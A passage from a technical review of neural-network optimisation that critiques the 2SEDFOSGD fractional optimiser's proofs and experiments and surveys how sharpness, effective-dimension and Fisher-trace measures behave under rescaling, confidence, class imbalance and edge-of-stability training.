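The reasoning is that a high 2sED marks a sensitive layer, where a lower $\alpha$ should prevent overshooting, and a low 2sED marks a flat region, where a higher $\alpha$ should bring in more memory. But lowering $\alpha$ shortens the step only if the layer's last change was shorter than 1. If the layer moved a distance of 2, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.98 to 0.97 makes the next step about 1% longer. Raising $\alpha$ weakens the influence of the past instead of strengthening it, because the last change enters with the exponent $1-\alpha$, which is zero at $\alpha=1$.

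The running estimate uses gradients computed with the training labels, so it is a form of the empirical Fisher and depends on how well the model fits. It also covers only the parameters visited during training, whereas the definition of the 2sED averages over the whole parameter space. Storing the full matrix for a layer with 784 inputs and 100 outputs would take about 25 gigabytes. The partial diagonal approximations that Partohaghighi and colleagues mention save memory but generally raise the estimated effective dimension.

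### How far the reading can move the step

In their autoregressive experiments, Partohaghighi and colleagues set $\alpha_0=0.98$ and $\beta=0.01$. The ratio lies between 0 and 1, so $\alpha$ stays between 0.97 and 0.98. The table gives the number that multiplies the base learning rate.

| Last change, including $\delta$ | $\alpha=0.98$ | $\alpha=0.9793$ | $\alpha=0.97$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.966 | 0.965 | 0.949 |
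| 0.001 | 0.881 | 0.877 | 0.826 |
| 0.000001 | 0.767 | 0.760 | 0.672 |

For a last change of 0.001, varying $\alpha$ over its entire range changes the power term by 7%, and the gamma function reduces the overall effect to 6%. Even when the layer hardly moves, the overall effect is about 12%. The middle column uses the value that Partohaghighi and colleagues measured in one of their runs, and all its entries are within 1% of those for the fixed order of 0.98.

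Within this narrow range, a layer's 2sED depends mostly on its size, because the generalisation bound requires a weight $\zeta$ of at least 2/3 on the raw parameter count. Suppose a network has one layer of 78,400 weights and another of 1,000, and the running Fisher estimate of each holds 100 equally strong, perpendicular gradients. With $\zeta=2/3$ and a resolution of 0.1, the 2sED is about 52,350 for the larger layer, of which the Fisher term contributes only 82, and about 717 for the smaller.

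The ratios are then 1 and 0.014, and the orders are 0.9700 and 0.9799. Replacing the 2sED with the number of weights gives the same orders to four decimal places. With these settings, the algorithm in effect gives large layers a slightly lower learning rate, which could be done more directly. A smaller $\zeta$ would let the curvature matter more, but would leave the range that the bound covers.

### Convergence proofs that do not use the signal

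For convex losses and a base learning rate of $\mu_0/\sqrt t$, Partohaghighi and colleagues state that the smallest expected excess loss in the first $T$ steps falls as $1/\sqrt T$. Their final inequality has a factor of $1+\ln T$ in the numerator, which is about 15 after a million steps. They drop this factor because $\ln T/\sqrt T$ tends to zero, but that proves only that the bound tends to zero. The inequality supports a rate of $\ln T/\sqrt T$.

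A more serious gap is that the proof bounds the excess loss by a constant times the squared gradient, which convexity does not guarantee. For $\theta^4$ at $\theta=0.01$, the excess loss is $10^{-8}$ and the squared gradient is $1.6\times10^{-11}$, and the ratio of the first to the second grows without limit as $\theta$ approaches the minimum at 0. The conclusion may still be true, since plain SGD has well-known guarantees of a similar kind for convex losses, but this proof does not establish it.

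The theorem for non-convex losses uses a base learning rate of $\mu_0/t^\rho$, with $\rho$ between 0.5 and 1. The smallest expected squared gradient norm over $T$ steps then falls at least as fast as $1/T^{1-\rho}$. With $\rho=0.75$, halving this bound takes 16 times as many steps.

Neither proof gives any credit to the effective dimension. The 2sED appears in a single lemma, which shows that it is finite, so that $\alpha$ can stay between 0 and 1. An algorithm that drew $\alpha$ at random between 0.97 and 0.98 would have the same guarantees. If anything, the convex bound favours plain SGD, because its leading term contains the ratio between the largest and smallest values that the fractional factor can take, and that ratio is smallest when $\alpha$ is always 1. (Both papers also place $\Gamma(2-\alpha)$ between 1 and 1.6. It actually lies between 0.886 and 1, which affects only the constants.)

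Some theory uses fractional derivatives. *Convergence Analysis of Fractional Gradient Descent* derives bounds that link fractional derivatives to ordinary ones and uses them to prove convergence results for fractional gradient descent in several settings.

### Recovering two coefficients

The main experiment estimates the two coefficients of an autoregressive model, in which each value of a series depends on the previous two:

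$$y(k) = 1.5\,y(k-1) - 0.7\,y(k-2) + \text{noise}$$

The loss is half the squared prediction error. Partohaghighi and colleagues report that, with normally distributed noise of variance 0.5, both FOSGD and 2SEDFOSGD reached accurate estimates over 1,400 steps, and that 2SEDFOSGD had smaller errors and a smoother path.

This is an odd test for an algorithm that adapts to changing curvature, because the loss is quadratic and its expected Hessian has the same eigenvalues, about 8.3 and 0.5, everywhere. The measured effective dimension can therefore change only because the Fisher estimate is noisy or the prediction errors shrink. The loss is also convex, although this is the only experiment in the paper on non-convex problems.

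The reported values don't fit the algorithm. The 2sED fluctuated between 5.25 and 5.45 for a model with two parameters. The definition allows values above the number of parameters at coarse resolutions, but if the Fisher matrix is rescaled and constant across the parameter space, a two-parameter model can reach 5.25 only with boxes at least 72% as wide as that space. At that resolution, the 2sED gives almost no information about how many directions matter.

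The value of $\alpha$ is harder to explain. If the largest reading was 5.45, the ratio was between 0.96 and 1, and $\alpha$ should have been about 0.970. Partohaghighi and colleagues report 0.9793, which implies a ratio of 0.07 and a largest reading of about 76. One of their formulas divides by an undefined quantity, $d_{\text{total}}$, but the surrounding text and the algorithm use the largest reading.

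At $\alpha=0.9793$, the learning rate is about 0.4% lower than at 0.98 when the parameter last changed by 0.001. A difference that small should not visibly separate two runs on the same data. If 2SEDFOSGD was clearly better, probably either the runs differed in something else, such as the noise or the starting point, or the code differed from the published algorithm.

The second version of the experiment uses heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme values are much more common, drawn from an $\alpha$-stable distribution with a tail index of 1.8. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the fractional order.) Partohaghighi and colleagues report spikes in the error of FOSGD and a steadier decline for 2SEDFOSGD, although FOSGD eventually settled at a similar error. The convex paper gives the noise a variance of 0.5, which is impossible because every $\alpha$-stable distribution with an index below 2 has infinite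 variance. The convergence theorems assume a finite variance, so they do not cover this case.

In the heavy-tailed run, the order $\alpha$ stayed near 0.989. This is inconsistent with the reported $\alpha_0=0.98$, because the algorithm subtracts a positive number from $\alpha_0$. A starting value of 0.99 with the same ratio of 0.07 would give 0.9893, so the run may have used a different setting from the one reported.

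FOSGD with a fixed order is the only baseline in these experiments. Partohaghighi and colleagues don't report two simple controls that would test whether the effective dimension contributes anything: FOSGD with $\alpha$ fixed at the average value that 2SEDFOSGD used, and plain SGD with a tuned learning rate.

### MNIST and CIFAR-100

The image experiments show a much larger difference. On CIFAR-100, Partohaghighi and colleagues report these accuracies:

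| Algorithm | Start | Peak | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2SEDFOSGD | 0.035 | 0.920 | 0.860 |
| FOSGD | 0.095 | 0.730 | 0.665 |

They call these test accuracies in the text and training accuracies in the figure caption. Training accuracy is more plausible, because standard image networks trained from scratch usually reach around 75% to 80% on the CIFAR-100 test images, and 92% would be remarkable for any optimiser. If these are training accuracies, they measure how well the network fitted its training data and don't show how well it generalises.

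All six figures are multiples of 0.005, as they would be if accuracy were measured on 200 images at a time. The CIFAR-100 test set has 10,000 images. An accuracy measured on 200 images would typically be off by about three percentage points, which could explain some of the drop from peak to end but not the final gap of 19.5 points between the algorithms.

The cause of that gap is hard to determine because the description of the experiment omits the network, the learning rate, the batch size, the number of repeated runs, and the values of $\alpha_0$ and $\beta$. With $\alpha_0=0.98$ and $\beta=0.01$, the two algorithms' learning rates would be within about 12% of each other, which rarely matters much unless one of the runs is close to instability. A larger $\beta$ could change the learning rate far more. With $\alpha_0=0.9$ and $\beta=0.3$, for example, and a last change of 0.001, a layer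 with the highest reading would get a learning rate seven times lower than under fixed-order FOSGD. The experiment would then be comparing two learning rates, and FOSGD would need its own tuning to make the comparison fair.

On MNIST, Partohaghighi and colleagues compare several combinations of $\alpha_0$ and $\zeta$ but give no accuracies in the text. The abstract of the journal version (*Uzbek Mathematical Journal*, 2025) mentions only the autoregressive experiments.

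### Sweeping the order by hand

In the tail-index paper, Partohaghighi and colleagues tested FOSGD with fixed orders, without the 2sED, on unbalanced data. They removed images from MNIST so that each digit's class was a constant fraction of the size of the previous one. If the largest class were 100 times the size of the smallest, each class would be about 60% as large as the one before. The "indexes" in the title are ten separate training scenarios, not a statistical tail index like the 1.8 above.

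For each scenario they tried ten orders $\alpha$ from 0.6 to 0.99. Accuracy on the test images was between about 0.93 and 0.98 and generally rose with $\alpha$, though one scenario did best with a much lower order. They settled on 0.99, the highest order they tried, then compared learning rates from 0.001 to 0.5 and found that 0.5 was best.

These two results probably have the same cause. If the gradient is steady and plain SGD would take steps of length 0.01, FOSGD settles at steps of 0.0096 for $\alpha=0.99$ and 0.00057 for $\alpha=0.6$, which is 17 times shorter. Changing $\alpha$ at a fixed base rate therefore also changes the actual learning rate, and in these experiments larger learning rates worked better. Isolating the effect of the order would require retuning the learning rate for each value of $\alpha$.

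Partohaghighi and colleagues conclude that fractional calculus can improve on standard SGD, but they report no run of it ($\alpha=1$). The trend towards $\alpha=1$ suggests that standard SGD would have done about as well. They chose the order and the learning rate by accuracy on the test images, so the final accuracy of more than 0.97 is slightly optimistic.

*Fractional-order Jacobian Matrix Differentiation and Its Application in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) reports similar results for a related optimiser. It finds that the best order for fractional gradient descent is usually between 0.9 and 1.0, and describes the fractional term as a built-in learning-rate schedule. It finds that fractional SGD follows a less smooth path than ordinary SGD, whereas Partohaghighi and colleagues present smoothness as one of the benefits of their method.

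### Independent tests of fractional optimisers

Raubitzek and colleagues compared 21 optimisers in a much more careful study, with 40 runs for each configuration. They cite 2SEDFOSGD as a method that adapts the order but did not test it. The closest method they tested is AOFGD, which lowers the order when the gradient grows and raises it when the gradient shrinks. Like FOSGD, AOFGD rescales the current gradient and stores no past ones.

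One test used the Himmelblau function, a standard surface with four equally deep minima, both plain and with small ripples added at many scales. On the plain surface, SGD reached a minimum in all 40 runs and the SGD version of AOFGD in about 35. On the rippled surface, the Adam version of AOFGD succeeded in 29 runs and ordinary Adam in 23. That is the best result for an adaptive order in these tests, but with 40 runs each, a difference of six could easily be chance. On the harder Ackley function, which has a nearly flat outer region and one narrow minimum, AOFGD and SGD each succeeded in about three of 40 runs.

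Real fractional memory did not help on the plain Himmelblau surface either. The memory-based versions of SGD also reached a minimum every time, but plain SGD was the fastest of the 21 methods. Plain SGD took 0.57 seconds per run, compared with 1.58 seconds for the method with the lowest final loss.

Raubitzek and colleagues then trained small networks on ten classification datasets. On a dataset for predicting whether a climate simulation will crash, the best of 222 configurations used a fractional version of the optimiser Adadelta and reached 91.25% accuracy. Ordinary Adadelta reached 91.20%, a difference far smaller than the standard deviation of about 1.7 points between runs of a single configuration. They conclude that fractional methods are useful in selected combinations but are not a universal replacement for the standard ones.

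## When the reading changes but the model's complexity does not

An optimiser like 2SEDFOSGD adjusts its steps whenever its estimate of effective dimension changes, so the estimate should change only when the model's complexity does. But curvature also depends on the scale of the weights, the confidence of the predictions, the mix of classes in the data, the stage of training and the learning rate. These effects are separate from estimation error and would remain even if every eigenvalue were computed exactly.

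### One function, two sets of weights

Take the model $f(x) = abx$, which has two parameters, and fit it to data with slope 1. If the squared inputs average 1, the loss is $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, and every pair with $ab=1$ fits perfectly. At such a pair the Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 1 \\ 1 & a^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its only non-zero eigenvalue is $a^2+b^2$. The models at $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ make the same prediction for every input, but the eigenvalue is 2 at the first point and 100.01 at the second, and MacKay's count at $z=1$ rises from 0.67 to 0.99.

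Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that ReLU networks have the same freedom. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive $\alpha$ and dividing the next layer's by $\alpha$ leaves the output unchanged, because scaling a ReLU unit's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. This divides the curvatures within the first layer by $\alpha^2$ and multiplies those within the second by $\alpha^2$. Any minimum with some curvature therefore has equivalent minima whose largest eigenvalue is as large as we like.

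Rescaling can inflate more than the largest eigenvalue. If the Hessian has rank $r$, rescaling can push all but $n_{\min}$ of its non-zero eigenvalues above any chosen level, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of weights in the smallest layer. For a ReLU network with layers of 78,400 and 1,000 weights and a Hessian of rank 20,000, rescaling can make at least 19,000 eigenvalues grow without limit and raise MacKay's count at any fixed $z$ above 18,999.

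Rescaling the layers also changes counts that compare the eigenvalues with each other. In the formula of Singh and colleagues for two-layer linear networks, when the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, the curvatures are the sums $\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2$, with one singular value from each layer. For a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and singular values 1 and 1 in the first layer and 1 and 2 in the second, the non-zero curvatures are 2, 2, 5 and 5. Multiplying the first layer by 10 and dividing the second by 10 changes them to 100.01, 100.01, 100.04 and 100.04.

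| Measure | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 4 | 4 |
| MacKay's count, $z=1$ | 3.00 | 3.96 |
| Effective rank | 2.80 | 4.00 |
| Participation ratio | 3.38 | 4.00 |
| Box count at this point, $\kappa=100$ | 4.52 | 4.61 |

The box count moves least, because it divides by the average curvature and then takes logarithms.

Maddox and colleagues knew about the problem and compare only models with the same parameterisation, meaning the same way of turning parameters into a function. This rules out comparing a network with normalised weights to one without, but it does not separate $(1,1)$ from $(10, 0.1)$, which are two settings of a single model. In practice, training favours the first pair. Weight decay penalises the second pair more because its squared length is 100.01 rather than 2, and a learning rate above 0.02 makes the second pair unstable. Singh and colleagues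 cite earlier results that both weight decay and training at the edge of stability tend to balance the layers of linear networks. Networks trained with one recipe, like those of Maddox and colleagues, should thus have roughly comparable scales, but networks trained with different learning rates or weight decays may not.

Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, replies instead that rescaling distorts the gradient just as badly, yet people still use gradient descent. At $(1.1, 1)$ the gradient of the toy loss is $(0.1, 0.11)$. At the equivalent point $(11, 0.1)$ it is $(0.01, 1.1)$, about seven times as long and almost entirely along $b$. This is a fair answer to the claim that curvature is useless, but it doesn't make readings from two different runs comparable.

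### Measures that ignore the scale

In the Bayesian derivation, the count compares the posterior with the prior. The toy example goes wrong by using $z=1$ at both points, which applies the same prior to a weight of 10 and a weight of 0.1. When $a$ is multiplied by 10 and $b$ is divided by 10, the prior should become ten times wider for $a$ and ten times narrower for $b$. The count at $(10, 0.1)$ is then 0.67 again.

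Adaptive sharpness includes this correction. It measures how much the loss rises when each weight changes by a given percentage of its own size. This is equivalent to multiplying each Hessian entry by the sizes of the two weights involved. For $abx$, the rescaled Hessian is a matrix of ones at every point with $ab=1$, so its largest eigenvalue is always 2. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues check that the correction covers the rescalings found in ResNets and vision transformers in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023).

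Other parameter changes that preserve the function still affect the reading. Suppose the slope is $a_1b_1+a_2b_2$, with $a = b = (1, 0)$. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees leaves the slope at 1 but halves the adaptive eigenvalue from 2 to 1. Attention layers allow this kind of rotation because their output depends on two of their matrices only through the product.

Adaptive curvature can also change in a classifier whose predictions stay the same. Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between the class scores, so adding the same vector to every row of the last weight matrix changes no predictions. Suppose the weights for two classes are 1 and $-1$. Adding 100 gives 101 and 99. The plain Hessian does not change, but the sum of the adaptive curvatures for these two weights becomes 10,001 times as large. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) proves that such shifts can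 send a common type of flatness measure to infinity, and that multiplying the measure by a correction factor almost never fixes this when there are more than two classes. The paper instead takes the lowest value of the measure over all equivalent shifts.

Researchers have been patching these measures for years. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) reported that rescaling individual neurons could still change the measures available at the time, and described the general problem as unsolved. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) normalises the spectrum by its size and takes its entropy. It describes the result as unchanged by rescaling whole layers. The linear network above seems to be a counterexample, since rescaling its layers changes its normalised eigenvalues from 0.14, 0.14, 0.36 and 0.36 to four values of 0.25.

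A more principled approach is to measure curvature relative to a metric, the matrix that defines distances between parameter settings. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) does this by multiplying the Hessian by the inverse of the metric. The result has the same eigenvalues in any coordinates, provided that the metric is converted too, even if it started out as ordinary distance. This handles the case where the same model is written in new coordinates. It does not make the eigenvalues at $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$ equal, because the two points have different surroundings under ordinary distance.

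*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) proves that its Fisher-based sharpness stays the same when a change of parameters preserves the function, whereas the trace of the Hessian can take any size. Measuring curvature relative to the Fisher matrix has a drawback for counting effective dimensions, however. Where the model fits well, the Hessian is close to the Fisher matrix, so dividing one by the other gives a curvature of 1 in every direction that is not flat, and the count reduces to the rank. Flat directions also make the Fisher matrix impossible to invert.

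*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) instead merges all equivalent settings into one point and measures flatness on the resulting quotient space. For $abx$, one could use the slope $s=ab$ as the only coordinate. The loss is then $\tfrac12(s-1)^2$, so the curvature is 1 and the count at $z=1$ is 0.50, whichever weights produced the slope. This is the cleanest idea of the group, but applying it to a deep network requires listing the network's symmetries first.

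Invariance may not help a measure predict performance. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the largest rise in loss when every weight could change by up to 0.2% of its size. Across 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors between 21.8% and 37.2%, the correlation between this rise and test error was close to zero or negative. Across 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, even though accuracy on one set of trick questions ranged from 5% to 55%.

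They then trained 200 ResNets and 200 transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with a training error of at most 1%. Among the ResNets, sharpness correlated well with test error within groups that used the same data augmentation, but across groups the correlation was 0.30 for one version of the measure and $-0.36$ for the other. Sharpness did correlate with the learning rate in both kinds of network.

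One reason may be that no single measure suits all data. For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i = u_iv_i$, one rescaled version of average sharpness equals the sum of the $|\beta_i|$, and the worst-case version equals the largest $|\beta_i|$. The coefficients $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5)$ have sums of 1 and 2 but maxima of 1 and 0.5, so the two versions rank them in opposite orders. The sum is the better guide if few coefficients matter in the true pattern, and the maximum is better if they all do. Andriushchenko and colleagues did not test MacKay's count, and their networks were more varied than the ones on which it did well.

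### Confident predictions flatten the loss

Under cross-entropy, a classifier's curvature can fall just because its predictions become more confident. Suppose a two-class model has one weight $w$, every input is $1$ or $-1$, and the label is the input's sign. The probability of the correct label is $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$ and the curvature is $p(1-p)$. The table uses $z = 0.01$ on the scale of the average loss.

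| Weight | Probability of correct label | Curvature | MacKay's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.50 |
| 9.2 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

Every positive weight assigns the same labels, but the count falls from half a direction to almost nothing between the second row and the third. The fall is correct in one sense, because once the model's predictions are nearly certain, the data no longer determine how large the weight should be. It does not mean that the classifier has become simpler.

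Granziol turned this into a prediction. Weight decay keeps weights small and predictions modest, so it should make a minimum sharper while improving performance on new examples. Softmax regression on MNIST, with 7,850 parameters and 1,000 passes through the data, behaved as expected:

| Weight decay | Validation accuracy (%) | Largest eigenvalue | Mean eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.48 | 12.26 | 0.0132 |
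| 0.0001 | 94.00 | 14.17 | 0.0153 |
| 0.0005 | 94.08 | 15.84 | 0.0171 |

A network with 100 hidden units and a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-100 followed the same pattern. On VGG-16, a larger image network, an adaptive optimiser that averages its parameters over many steps generalised better than SGD, even though its solution was about 30 times sharper. In networks with batch normalisation, Granziol found a far stronger effect when computing the curvature in evaluation mode, the setting used for predictions, than in training mode. Gabdullin saw eigenvalues shrink over hundreds of extra passes while accuracy stayed level, and growing confidence may well explain this too.

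Matching $z$ to the weight decay removes much of the distortion. With a weight decay of 0.01, the one-weight model settles at $w = 3.36$, where the curvature is 0.032. With 0.0001, it settles at 7.23, where the curvature is 0.00072. Using $z=0.01$ for both gives counts of 0.76 and 0.07, which makes the less regularised model look simpler. Setting $z$ to each run's own weight decay gives 0.76 and 0.88, so the less regularised model has the higher count, as expected. The method fails for runs without weight decay, because $z=0$ reduces the count to the rank.

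For those runs, Andriushchenko and colleagues describe a normalisation proposed by Tsuzuku and others. It divides the scores for each example by their standard deviation across the classes before computing the loss, so multiplying the last layer by a constant has no effect. With two classes, this removes too much information, because every pair of unequal scores becomes $1$ and $-1$, and every correct prediction gets a probability of 0.88, however close the example is to the boundary. With many classes, it keeps more of the differences between scores. On the ImageNet transformers, the normalised sharpness clearly separated models trained with dropout or a related technique from the rest, but that split did not correspond to test error.

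### Class balance and the scale of the inputs

The data can change the curvature even when the architecture and the quality of the fit stay the same. Singh and colleagues work this out for linear networks trained to classify with squared error. If the layers are balanced, the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance $v$, and the network fits every label exactly, the sharpness is

$$\lambda_{\max} = L\,v^{1/L}\,\alpha_{\max}^{\,1-1/L}$$

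where $L$ is the number of layers and $\alpha_{\max}$ is the share of the training examples that belong to the largest class. For two layers, unit variance and ten equal classes, the sharpness is 0.63. If one class has 55% of the examples and the other nine have 5% each, it is 1.48.

Singh and colleagues point out that the lopsided dataset is intuitively easier to learn. A dataset with only one class would be trivial to learn, yet it would give the sharpest solution. Cohen and colleagues had reported lower peak sharpness on simpler datasets, and the two groups have not reconciled their findings.

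MacKay's count works better here. With ten inputs and ten classes, there are 100 non-zero curvatures. At $z=0.1$, the count is 86.3 directions for equal classes and 83.4 for the lopsided ones, so it drops slightly while the sharpness more than doubles. The extra sharpness lies in one direction that already counted almost in full.

The training data also affects the reading. Multiplying every input by 10, as a change of units might do, raises $v$ by a factor of 100. The sharpness of a two-layer network then rises tenfold, and that of a four-layer network about threefold. Standardising the inputs before training prevents this. Class imbalance is harder to correct afterwards, because the weights depend on the class shares, so measuring the curvature on a balanced sample would not undo its effect. It is safest to compare readings only between models trained on the same data.

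The theory's link between class balance and sharpness held with standard unbalanced starting weights and with a tanh nonlinearity, but with raw, correlated inputs, sharpness had no consistent relationship with the largest class share. For real images, the geometry of the inputs probably matters more than the class balance.

### Readings taken away from a minimum

The discussion so far concerns models that have finished training, but a controller uses curvature measured during training, when the normal approximation behind the Bayesian count can fail. In a direction of strong negative curvature, the approximation would have negative precision, which is impossible for a normal distribution.

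In the toy model, the count can give odd results away from the minima, where the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian are $2ab-1$. At $(0.5, 0.5)$ the eigenvalues are 0.75 and $-0.25$, and at $z=1$ the count is $0.43 - 0.33 = 0.10$. At $(0,0)$ the eigenvalues are 1 and $-1$, which makes the count infinite at $z=1$ and $-0.67$ at $z=2$. Training is about to move along the direction of negative curvature, which is neither flat nor determined by the data.

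A deeper objection to interpreting the sign of the curvature is that it can depend on the choice of coordinates wherever the gradient is nonzero. Dinh and colleagues' rule for how the Hessian changes under a change of parameters includes the gradient times the second derivative of the conversion, a term that vanishes where the gradient is zero. For example, the loss $L=\theta$ has zero curvature near any positive $\theta$. Writing $\theta=\eta^2$ makes the curvature 2, and writing $\theta=\log\eta$ makes it $-1/\eta^2$.

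The Gauss-Newton and Fisher matrices have no such term. A change of coordinates alters the sizes of their eigenvalues but not how many are non-zero, so they are the better choice during training. The number of non-zero eigenvalues is then the number of directions the data would determine in a linear approximation of the network at the current point. At $(0,0)$ this number is zero, because small changes to either weight have no first-order effect on the output, although the data will determine one direction by the end of training.

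The meaning of sharpness changes in a similar way. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, the worst-case rise in loss within a small region reflects the curvature only at a minimum. Elsewhere, the slope dominates, so sharpness mostly measures how steeply the loss is still falling. They therefore limited the CIFAR-10 comparison to networks with almost no training error. ImageNet models often finish training with much higher error.

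### When the controller changes what it measures

A learning-rate controller that measures curvature also changes it, because the network's sharpness adapts to the learning rate.

*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* measures this dependence. Lee and Lee trained the same small network from the same starting weights with ten optimisers and learning rates from $10^{-7}$ upwards, for 200,000 steps with batches of 4,096 images. They plotted the final sharpness against the effective learning rate, which for standard momentum of 0.9 is ten times the nominal rate. The curves for different optimisers almost coincided until each optimiser reached its own edge of stability. As the rate increased, the sharpness first fell, then rose, and finally fell in proportion to one over the rate. The same sharpness can therefore occur at three different learning rates, so a controller cannot determine from that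 value alone whether to raise or lower the rate.

In *Stepping on the Edge*, Roulet, Agarwala and colleagues (2024) studied controllers that set the learning rate from measurements made during training. They tested two classical methods with full gradients. A line search tries several step sizes and keeps one that lowers the loss enough. The "quadratically greedy" rule measures the slope and curvature along the step and moves to the minimum of the matching parabola. Both often lowered the loss more in a single step than a constant learning rate did, but both ended up behind it on the deep learning tasks tried. The learning rate fell by three orders of magnitude during training while the sharpness rose, and their product stayed just under 2. The gradient grew by less than a factor of ten, which was not enough to offset the smaller learning rate.

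Under a constant learning rate $\eta$, large oscillations along the steepest direction hold the sharpness near $2/\eta$. A controller that always keeps the rate slightly below the stability limit prevents those oscillations, and nothing else lowers the sharpness.

Some arithmetic shows how the loop runs away. Let descent raise the sharpness by 1 per unit of training time, starting from 10, and let the controller always set $\eta = 1.9/\lambda_{\max}$:

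1. Each step multiplies the swing by $1-1.9 = -0.9$, so the swings die out.
2. The sharpness rises by $\eta$ per step, since nothing opposes it.
3. The controller reads the higher sharpness and lowers $\eta$.

After 10,000 steps the sharpness is about 195 and the learning rate has fallen from 0.19 to 0.0097. A constant rate of 0.19 would have held the sharpness near 10.5 and covered 1,900 units of training time, compared with 185 under the controller. Since training time determines how many directions a model learns, the model trained with the controller would have learned fewer.

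Readings are also delayed. In the same example, the learning rate of $1.9/\lambda_{\max}$ leaves a safety margin of 5%. Early in training, the sharpness grows enough to use up this margin in three steps, so a controller that measures the curvature every ten steps will regularly overshoot. Once the sharpness has reached 195, the margin lasts about 1,000 steps. The delay therefore matters most at the start of training, when the curvature changes fastest.

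Smoothing makes the delay worse. Single readings of the sharpness vary so much near the edge of stability that Lee and Lee used the median of 51 samples. That works for a plot, but a controller can only use past samples, and the median of the last 51 readings of a steadily rising quantity is the one from 25 samples ago. A running average that keeps 98% of its old value at each step lags by 49 steps. Still, Roulet and colleagues found smoothing useful with small batches, and with optimisers such as Adam that average their own gradients, so a usable signal requires some delay.

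Their remedy is to aim for the edge instead of staying below it. The method, called CDAT, sets

$$\eta = \sigma\,\frac{\text{slope along the step}}{\text{curvature along the step}}$$

With $\sigma=1$ this is the greedy rule. With $\sigma=2$ the step crosses the parabola and lands at the same height on the other side, so it makes no progress if the parabola is accurate. On a fixed quadratic loss, $\sigma=1$ would therefore be better. But on networks trained with full gradients, $\sigma=2$ always beat $\sigma=1$, and it matched or beat a carefully tuned constant rate. The sharpness fell slightly during training and the learning rate rose early on, much like the warm-up that engineers usually set by hand. A value of 2.0625 was better still on all but one task, and 2.5 generally made training diverge.

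With small batches the advantage mostly disappeared. The best $\sigma$ fell as batches got smaller, and at some sizes the greedy rule performed best. This fits the good results others have had with line searches on small batches, and it may explain why the decrease-ratio controller of de Roos and colleagues, which aims for the same point as $\sigma=1$, worked as well as it did. Roulet and colleagues admit that their simple model does not fully account for CDAT. It predicts runaway sharpening for any $\sigma$ below 2 and divergence above 2, but in practice a range of values around 2 worked.

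A controller that uses effective dimension instead of sharpness has weaker feedback, because one very steep direction adds at most 1 to MacKay's count. The feedback in 2SEDFOSGD is in the harmful direction, because a higher reading usually shortens the step, and shorter steps allow more curvature, which can raise the reading again. Its range at the published settings is probably too narrow for this feedback to grow out of control.

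### The Fisher trace as an early warning

If small steps let the curvature grow, a rise in curvature early in training might be a sign that the learning rate is too low. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, tested this with the trace of the true Fisher matrix. They trained image networks with different learning rates and recorded the trace within the first two to seven passes through the data, roughly when it peaked. On ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, runs with a higher early trace ended with lower test accuracy. Results were similar when they varied the batch size on the two CIFAR datasets.

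In the clearest case, a network trained on the TinyImageNet dataset with a learning rate of 0.001 showed a sharp early jump in the trace, named "catastrophic Fisher explosion", and then overfitted badly. A rate of 0.0316 avoided both.

The correlation alone proves little, because the learning rate could cause both the high trace and the poor accuracy. They therefore kept the learning rate between a thirtieth and a tenth of its best value and added a penalty on the trace. The penalty is the squared length of a batch gradient computed with labels drawn from the model. The program recomputes it every ten steps. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

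| Network and dataset | Best learning rate | Small rate | Small rate with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, TinyImageNet | 54.67 | 52.57 | 56.73 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 45.86 | 36.86 | 49.87 |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 76.94 | 71.32 | 79.66 |

The penalty more than made up for the bad learning rate. Adding it to training with the best learning rate and data augmentation raised accuracy in four of five settings, by about five points in two of them. Starting the penalty later in training gave clearly worse results.

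In another experiment, Jastrzębski and colleagues isolated the effect of the early phase by training two networks for 20 passes, one with strong regularisation and one with weak, and then continuing eight copies of each with the weak setting. The copies that had passed through a region of low trace ended in flatter minima.

They think the trace matters because of mislabelled examples, which have larger gradients than correctly labelled ones, so a penalty on gradient size slows the learning of bad labels more than good ones. With a quarter of the CIFAR-100 labels replaced at random, the penalty raised VGG-11's accuracy from 41.74% to 60.18%, compared with 52.31% for a standard remedy called mixup. On a 52-layer ResNet, mixup did better, reaching 61.61% against 58.31% for the penalty.

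Penalising gradients computed with random labels worked almost as well as penalising the Fisher trace, giving 79.76% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Early in training the model's predictions are close to random, so the two penalties are nearly the same. The benefit may come from keeping gradients small in the first few passes, in which case the trace need not be treated as a measure of complexity.

The trace has no absolute threshold for raising an alarm. Jastrzębski and colleagues chose when to measure it separately for each dataset, and like any curvature measure it depends on the scale of the weights and the network's confidence. It can rank short runs of the same network on the same data, which makes it possible to drop a poor learning rate after a few passes. Jastrzębski and colleagues experimented only on images. They found that the penalty slows learning on correctly labelled examples, which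 makes it hard to use when the learning rate is so small that the network already struggles to fit the data.

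## Measuring complexity where the curvature is zero

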